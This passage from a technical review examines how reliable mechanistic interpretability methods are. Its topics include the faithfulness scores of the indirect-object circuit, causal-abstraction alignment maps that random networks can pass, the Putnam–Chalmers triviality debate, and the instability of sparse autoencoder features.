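The last change can make a large difference to the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The score of nearly 150% is the most damaging result, because Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections. Ablating whole heads left some connections outside the circuit in place. With those removed, the circuit preferred the right name much more strongly than the model did. The 87% score therefore supports a looser claim than the one they made.

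Some scores on single prompts exceeded 10,000%, which is probably less serious than it sounds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that such extremes mostly come from dividing by a very small number. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 10,000% even though neither number is unusual. But *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full output probabilities of circuit and model, which avoids this problem, and still found large differences on some prompts, even harmless ones from the original task.

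Defenders of circuit research can accept most of these results. A reader commented on the blog post that a sufficiently clear question has a correct kind of ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can produce the behaviour from scratch, while averaging over similar prompts tests whether it can choose the right name when the model is already set to output a name. In the example above, d can only choose the right name, so its scores of 0% under zero ablation and 100% under averaging are both correct.

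A test on small models with known programs supports this reply. In earlier work, three automatic methods for finding circuits had performed fairly poorly on these models. Miller and colleagues noticed that the supposedly correct circuits assumed zero ablation, while the methods used activations from other prompts. Once they used the same ablation for both and had all the methods ablate connections, all three recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

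The reply doesn't cover every change in the table, though. If someone claims that a set of connections is the circuit, ablating whole heads tests a different claim. Researchers who average over four prompts instead of a hundred aren't asking a different scientific question either, and Miller and colleagues suspect that such small averages still push the model towards particular wrong names. The reply also depends on researchers choosing their question before they see the scores, since someone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any circuit look good.

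### Prompts with both names repeated

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on prompts where its algorithm should fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice and discarding every repeated name leaves no name to output. In another version, "Mary" appears three times, so discarding the most frequent name would leave the wrong one.

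| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model usually still chose "Mary", which the three-step algorithm can't explain. The circuit did even better, but only because of the ablation. In the original prompts "John" is always the repeated name, so the circuit includes routes from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". The ablation cuts every route outside the circuit, so the heads can detect only the repetition of "John", and the circuit reliably avoids that name. In the full model, several of these heads respond to both repetitions.

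Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 connections added to the original 110 when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. Faithfulness was 0.765 and 0.778, respectively. They also found that the model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", apparently because one head attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The three-step algorithm does not use the order of the names. The results on these prompts therefore fit the claim about where the computation takes place much better than the claim about which algorithm it follows.

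### Formal hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, applied three strict tests to six circuits. The indirect-object circuit failed all three:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. The circuit did so on only 24%.
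- **Independence:** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance. The two were still related.
- **Minimality:** No connection should be superfluous. About 20% of them could go with little effect on faithfulness.

The tests are demanding but passable, since two circuits that people had deliberately built into models passed all of them. A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still approximate the model well. For example, a circuit that was always 1% worse than the model would fail it completely.

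The circuit did much better against random circuits. It was more faithful than those containing 90% of the model's connections, so its score is very unlikely to be luck. However, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from prompts with different names. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

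Beating random circuits is also a weak test for a circuit found by search. All 75 of the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. A search can produce a good score by choosing to ablate components whose effects happen to cancel out, as a comment on the post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* explains. A fairer comparison would use the same search for the false explanation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does something close to this. It repeats its entire selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable, and checks whether the real result still stands out. It does not treat passing this test as evidence that the selected heads are the only ones that could do the job.

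### Whether the same method finds the same circuit again

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, but researchers now usually use automatic methods. These methods estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates across prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. A reliable method should find similar circuits in similar data.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this on three language models and three tasks, including the indirect-object task, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from randomly resampled data had an average overlap of 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

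Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when measured exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied across prompts by about half its average. A popular fast approximation made the relative variation larger. Changing the method's settings could also produce almost completely different circuits. For the indirect-object task in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.071. However, those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. The results show that the methods can be unreliable, but circuits this inaccurate are hardly serious rival explanations.

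Common methods for estimating a connection's importance follow its activation as the input gradually changes from one prompt to another, and give every step equal weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the activation changes during it. Across their tests, including the indirect-object task, circuits from resampled data overlapped at least as much as they did with equal weighting, and often more.

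Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on different connections for different sentence templates of the same task. For matching verbs to subjects, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Nainani and colleagues, by contrast, found that all 26 heads reappeared on their changed prompts. The two findings are compatible if the model reuses heads but connects them differently, and Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different connections can still work on each other's inputs.

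*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for the indirect-object task transfer from one type of prompt to others, but did not settle the question. One circuit, found by a fast method on prompts with one name order and limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. Because it failed on the prompts it was found on, this result can't show whether a good circuit would transfer.

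Whether two models' circuits differ in size can also depend on the faithfulness score required. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Their indirect-object circuits are the same size at 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needs a much larger circuit than the other model to get close to 100%.

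Automatic methods don't yet reliably return the same circuit, at least partly because of poor estimation. It's unclear how much of this instability would remain with perfect estimates. Méloux and colleagues say that instability would be expected if several circuits fit the data equally well, but that it doesn't prove they do. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, standard statistical methods can deal with estimation error, but choosing between explanations that fit equally well requires asking new questions, for example through more targeted interventions.

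### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes like these arise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which ranks causal questions by how much evidence they need. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher rung.

The finding that name movers attend to the right name belongs on the lowest rung, association. It shows only that their attention correlates with the right answer. Ablation and patching belong on the next rung, intervention, because they show that changing certain heads changes the answers under the conditions tested. The 87% is a result of this kind, for one type of ablation and one set of prompts. As in the refusal example, it doesn't show that the behaviour arises only in the circuit, though researchers often write as if it did.

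The highest rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a particular case. For example, if GPT-2 small wrongly answered "John" on one prompt, would it have answered "Mary" had the S-inhibition heads ignored the second "Mary"? We can't answer this from an average over many prompts, especially when scores for single prompts vary so much.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out what would have happened if the model had not detected the repeated name, a researcher must first know which change to the activations amounts to not detecting it,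 and that depends on the explanation under test.

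## Random networks that pass the test for implementing an algorithm

To change one step of an algorithm inside a network, a researcher has to know which activations carry it. In the AND network, she could guess from the weights that each unit stored one input. Larger networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use a training procedure to find the alignment map. This makes swap tests practical in large models, but the procedure searches for the map with the highest score, and a flexible enough map can give a false explanation a high score.

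### How researchers learn an alignment map

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm, on this theory, if there is a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

Suppose two neurons hold n1 = a + b and n2 = a − b, where a and b are inputs of 0 or 1. Neither neuron stores a, but (n1 + n2)/2 = a and (n1 − n2)/2 = b. To copy a from the source input (1, 0) into the base input (0, 1), a researcher translates the base's activations, 1 and −1, into a = 0 and b = 1. She then replaces a with 1 and translates back, which gives n1 = 2 and n2 = 0. These are the activations for (1, 1), so the rest of the network behaves as if both inputs were 1.

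In a trained network, nobody knows these formulas in advance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual way to find them, called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many numbers will stand for each variable.
2. Start with an invertible map φ that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length.
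3. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply φ to both sets of activations.
4. Copy the numbers for one variable from the source's list into the base's list, apply the inverse of φ, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust φ to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, leaving the network's weights alone. Repeat with other pairs.

The researchers then measure the IIA on swaps kept out of training. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable needs its own neurons. A linear map can rotate or reflect the space of activations, much as in the example with n1 and n2. Their non-linear maps were neural networks built so that they could run backwards.

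### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
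- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The AND network shows how the proof works. We number its inputs so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. We then choose φ to turn the two activations for each input into two copies of its number, so the activations for (1, 0) become 3, 3 and those for (0, 1) become 2, 2. We treat the left copy as the variable "first input" and the right copy as "second input".

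The researcher now repeats the swap that failed earlier, with (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base. Swapping the left copy gives the pair 3, 2. No ordinary input produces this pair, so she can choose which activations it translates back into. The algorithm predicts "true", so she picks h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0.6. The network computes 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and outputs "true". Doing the same for the other eleven mixed pairs raises the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing the weights.

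If she chose different activations for some of the mixed pairs, she could get the same score for an algorithm that checks whether the inputs are equal and whether the first is true. In both cases, she has to work out the algorithm's answer for every mixed pair before building the map. The map therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to output both answers.

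Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting, but its conditions are fairly easy to meet. They proved that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random and their activations have unlimited precision. They also ran a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found that no two produced the same activations. However, a network with random weights doesn't solve the task, so the theorem based on their construction doesn't cover it. Experiments were needed to find out whether such a network could pass the test.

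### Scores on networks with random weights

In the main task, a network receives two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers, and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this checks each pair separately and then compares the results. It predicts "true" after about half of the swaps, so a network that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. With the most flexible non-linear map, a small network with random weights scored over 80%. With simpler maps, scores became high only gradually, as the network learned the task.

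The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeated the first name or the second. Under the non-linear map, models of every size had an IIA of 100% with random weights. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after full training, and their IIA was lower than before training, which shouldn't have happened if IIA measured what a model had learned.

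The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Flexible maps also made it harder to tell where a computation takes place. In the trained pair-comparison network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. That drop might suggest that the network uses the two match results earlier.

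For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those swaps right. With 1.28 million training swaps, it never got more than 55% of them right, probably because it couldn't store enough special cases. Maps were hard to find for this algorithm but not for most of the others, although *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that the maps in these experiments were strikingly difficult to find.

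### Putnam's rock

Philosophers debated a similar problem decades earlier. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

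His proof assumes that an object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s1 stand for all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second minute, and so on. These groups don't overlap, because no state recurs. Now define state a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and state b as "in s2, s4 or s6":

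| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical states | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State as defined | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Machine's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock goes through a and b exactly as the machine goes through A and B. Grouping the minutes differently would make the rock match any other machine. As with the AND network, someone who already knew the right sequence wrote it into the translation.

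### David Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the table describes only what happened on one occasion. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from a to b whenever it was in a, even if its surroundings had been slightly different. It would also have to make the right transitions from any states of the machine that didn't come up during those seven minutes. Another natural objection is that "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a real physical state, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw a precise line between natural and unnatural states.

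This counterfactual requirement is easy to meet. David Chalmers proves that any object containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock reliably moves through a series of states. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and each setting provides a new sequence for those of the automaton's states that haven't yet come up.

Adding inputs makes the test stricter, but a system can still pass without running the algorithm. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, while another checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, some grouping of its states makes it an implementation of the second, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

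David Chalmers's solution requires structured states. He describes a computation as a set of parts, each with its own state, and gives a rule for how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of the parts. To implement the computation, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' states. Very few objects meet these requirements for a complex computation.

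David Chalmers grants that his definition still admits some false implementations. For example, a system could have three parts that each store a complete record of all three parts and the input at every step. Every combination would then leave a unique trace, which a translation could map to the right meaning. But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. No real system is likely to work like this. Chalmers still thinks his definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers can move a variable around in memory.

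Other philosophers have challenged the reply. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite period, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on a particular run. David Chalmers could accept this, because he denies that one such sequence amounts to an implementation. Whether a mind needs more than the sequence is a hard question, but anyone who wants to control a network does need more, because control depends on what would happen if something changed. Oron Shagrir raises the separate problem that one system can implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer running two programs.

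### Whether his conditions exclude flexible maps

The counterfactual requirement doesn't exclude the non-linear maps. A swap test already shows what would happen if a variable had a different value, and the untrained Pythia models gave the predicted answer even on swaps held out from training. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

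David Chalmers's requirement that each variable have a separate region excludes them. In the AND example, each copy of the input's number depends on both h1 and h2, so neither variable has a unit of its own. But the requirement also excludes the harmless map for n1 and n2, which spreads a and b over both neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on the pair-comparison task found no match when each variable had to have its own neurons, but found one after a rotation. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out some of the more convincing cases along with the empty ones.

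His argument from size doesn't help either. The proof by Sutter and colleagues uses the same device as his growing system, since every number in the translated list identifies the whole input. But his system has to store its records physically. The records in the proof exist only in the translation, so the network stays the same size. His general idea of limiting what counts as an implementation is still useful, but for neural networks the limit has to apply to the complexity of the map.

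### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers use linear maps, partly because a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Allowing only linear maps also makes the test harder to pass.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The input contains three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R mean that the first, second and third pair match, respectively. The task is to compute (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R). A network can compute "P AND Q" and "Q AND R" and combine them with OR, or it can compute Q and "P OR R" and combine them with AND. They trained one network to use each algorithm and tested both algorithms on both networks:

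| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | Two ANDs, then OR | About 100% | About 100% |
| Two ANDs, then OR | Q and "P OR R", then AND | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Q and "P OR R", then AND | Q and "P OR R", then AND | About 100% | About 100% |
| Q and "P OR R", then AND | Two ANDs, then OR | About 65% | About 100% |

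Only the linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. This is good evidence that restricting the maps to linear ones can work, but these networks suited the restriction unusually well because Sutter and colleagues had trained them to store each variable in its own set of neurons, a special case of linear storage. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network stores its variables linearly.

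Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction in activation space and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so a linear map can't separate the positions. When they wrote, nobody had found a non-linear variable with a causal role in a large pretrained language model. This gives some support to linear maps, though researchers have mostly used linear tools to look.

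A low linear score may therefore mean that the network doesn't follow the algorithm, or that it stores the variables in non-linear form. In a network trained normally on the three-pair task, linear scores for the algorithm with two ANDs rose early in training and later fell in the last two layers. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have started storing the same variables non-linearly, but it may instead have stopped following the algorithm. The non-linear scores stayed nearly perfect, but they would probably be high in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

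The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that researchers may miss variables that are really there if they use only linear maps, but can find almost anything if they allow unrestricted ones. Researchers who train probes have long debated a similar choice, because a complex probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect that the network stores variables linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

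### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can identify the wrong part of a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations can produce the predicted output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

A network with three neurons shows how this can happen. For an input x, let n1 = x, n2 = 0 and n3 = x, and let the output be 2·n2 + n3, which always equals x. The output comes entirely from n3, because n2 is always 0 and n1 isn't used. Suppose a researcher claims that the average of n1 and n2 stores x. She takes x = 1 as the source, where this average is 0.5, and x = 0 as the base, where all three neurons are 0. She then sets the base's average to 0.5 while keeping the difference between n1 and n2 fixed, so both become 0.5. The output is now 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as she predicted. Her prediction also holds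 for every other pair of inputs, so her claim has an IIA of 100%.

According to Sutter and colleagues, a 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of a cause. In the example, changing the average of n1 and n2 changes the output, so the average is a cause if controlling the output is enough to make it one.

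But the researcher claimed to have found where the network stores x. She could have checked this by fixing both n1 and n2 at zero, which leaves every ordinary answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues likewise don't reject such swaps. They ask what further evidence would show that a swap is faithful to the network's mechanism.

### Testing the map on new kinds of input

A map that depends on special cases should fail when those cases change. In the main indirect-object experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest Pythia model with no names shared between the two sets. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights, while the non-linear map still scored perfectly on the fully trained model and the linear map still scored fairly high.

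This is probably the strongest evidence against dismissing non-linear maps altogether, because the same kind of map distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. But the new inputs have to differ from the training examples in the right way, because the random pair-comparison network scored over 80% on new examples drawn from the same distribution. The experiment with new names also tested only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether a wrong algorithm would have failed on the trained model.

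Geiger and colleagues go further and make generalisation central to explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map, since such a map gives a kind of control, but they say that some true claims of this kind explain little. Their example is a circuit for the pair-comparison task that checks the left pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never checks the right pair on its own. Whether the right pair matches can still be worked out by comparing the circuit's two results, so there is a translation under which the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. Under that translation, changing the result for the left pair means rewriting two of the circuit's functions.

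According to Geiger and colleagues, it is hard to ask for more if the aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But people usually want to predict what will happen with new inputs. If a child learns to compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair, she should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but can't compare them, the original explanation was too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

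This seems right about explanation, but it makes "implements" a very weak term. If nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, learning that a particular network implements a particular algorithm tells us little more than that it gives the right answers. Nearly all the evidence for one algorithm over another would then come from the predictions about new inputs.

### Comparing the score with null networks

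Researchers can also measure directly how often the test succeeds when the explanation is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study whose routine analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. The paper proposes treating claims about a network's internals as statistical claims about causes, and therefore asking whether the same result could have appeared without the supposed mechanism.

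To test an alignment map, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure on networks with random weights. Suppose she trains a new map for each of 99 such networks, and the trained network scores higher than all of them. If it were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. A trained Pythia model could not pass this test with the non-linear maps, because the random models already score 100%. A match then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it confirms almost nothing. The same check is useful for other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which can give plausible results on random networks.

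Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the salmon's apparent brain activity. Comparing a trained network with random ones doesn't resolve underdetermination as easily. It can show that a score reflects something the network learned, but a different algorithm might have produced the same score.

To choose between algorithms, researchers need null networks that solve the same task in another way, such as the networks trained on the three-pair task. The wrong algorithms scored about 65% and 75% there, so a linear score of 70% would be weak evidence for an algorithm, even though leaving the output unchanged after every swap would score only about 50%.

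## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as instruments built on a theory

Researchers can use an alignment map only to test an algorithm they have already thought of. In a large language model, they often don't know which variables to look for, so they start with a tool that produces candidates. A common choice is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its design rests on a theory of how networks store information, and it returns features whether or not the theory is true of the network.

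### What the equations assume

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, and gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE tries to recover those directions. For a list of activations x, it computes:

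f = σ(E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + d

The first line is the encoder, which works out how active each feature is. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most features are off. The second line is the decoder. It adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, and the result x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make this loss as small as possible over many millions of activations:

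loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Each part brings in an assumption:

| Part of the SAE | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|
| Each column of D is one fixed direction | A feature is a direction, the same in every context |
| D·f adds the directions together | Features combine by addition |
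| λ·‖f‖₁ makes activity costly | Few features are active at once |
| σ(E·x + e) turns a feature on above a threshold | A flat boundary separates inputs that have the feature from inputs that don't |
| ‖x − x̂‖² measures the error | Whatever accounts for more of the activations matters more |

These assumptions can produce features the network doesn't have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so a blue square gives the activations (1, 1). An SAE with separate features for blue and square reconstructs this perfectly with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single "blue square" feature, pointing along (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it perfectly, but with one activation of 1.41 and a penalty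 of 1.41λ. If the SAE has room for all nine combinations, training will tend to produce those instead of the six features the network uses.

### Structures that one design finds and another misses

The various kinds of SAE differ mainly in their activation function, σ. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each kind finds concepts only if the network arranges them the way the SAE's design assumes.

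Suppose a network stores the size of an object along one direction, with small objects at 1, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. In the original design, the ReLU SAE, a feature is active whenever a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. It can pick out the large objects, or the medium and large ones together, but no threshold picks out the medium ones alone. A feature that is active only when the value along that direction is close to 2 would pick them out.

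Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate only some of the clusters from the rest. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and nothing else. A feature that is active on every example of the concept scores 0.5 if two-thirds of the examples it is active on belong to other concepts. The ReLU SAE and a variant called JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, both reached 1 on a separable concept but never got above 0.5 on an inseparable one. Their own design, SpaDE, which compares the activations with learned reference points, reached 1 on both.

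Another popular design, TopK, keeps the k most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero. It therefore assumes that every input needs the same number of features. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of the variation within a concept only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the concept had, whereas the other designs adjusted the number of active features to the concept.

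They built these datasets to violate the assumptions, so the results don't show how often real networks violate them. But some real networks are known to, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In activations from an image model, SpaDE's best features also matched the image classes more closely than those of the other designs. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several special cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points, and argues that this choice determines what it means to recover a concept with a curved shape.

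### Different lists for the same network

If SAEs found the features that a network really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's weights before training. They paired up the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

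Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on a small Pythia model and found that they shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model shared 30%. The pair also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

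How much the features differ between SAEs depends on the SAEs' design. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

Two SAEs can produce different lists of features without contradicting each other, because each may find some of the network's features and miss others. They may also describe the same group of activations with different axes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report evidence for the second possibility from work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur from seed to seed. In that case,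 the SAEs find the same groups of dimensions but different features within them, so a claim that one particular feature is part of the network's mechanism has little support.

More training data makes an SAE's features more stable, but good reconstruction takes much less data than stable features do. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but the two shared only 2% of their features. With 50 million tokens, the overlap was 29%. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two SAEs' features will converge as data grows, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that all the best solutions contain the same features. It therefore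 isn't evidence that a single best set of features exists.

Leask and colleagues varied the number of features instead of the seed to test whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction supplied information that SAE lacked, while one that worsened the reconstruction duplicated information already there.

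Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features were narrower versions of features in a smaller SAE. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble features for "blue" and "square".

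To see whether features could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. It also assumes that each direction is a sum of a few others, so it would have returned a list of parts in any case. Its parts also closely resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which is better evidence that the original features can be divided.

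### Scores that random components can reach

Researchers usually judge features by how easy they are to describe. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses it to predict where else the feature is active. The feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on null networks, which were the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers.

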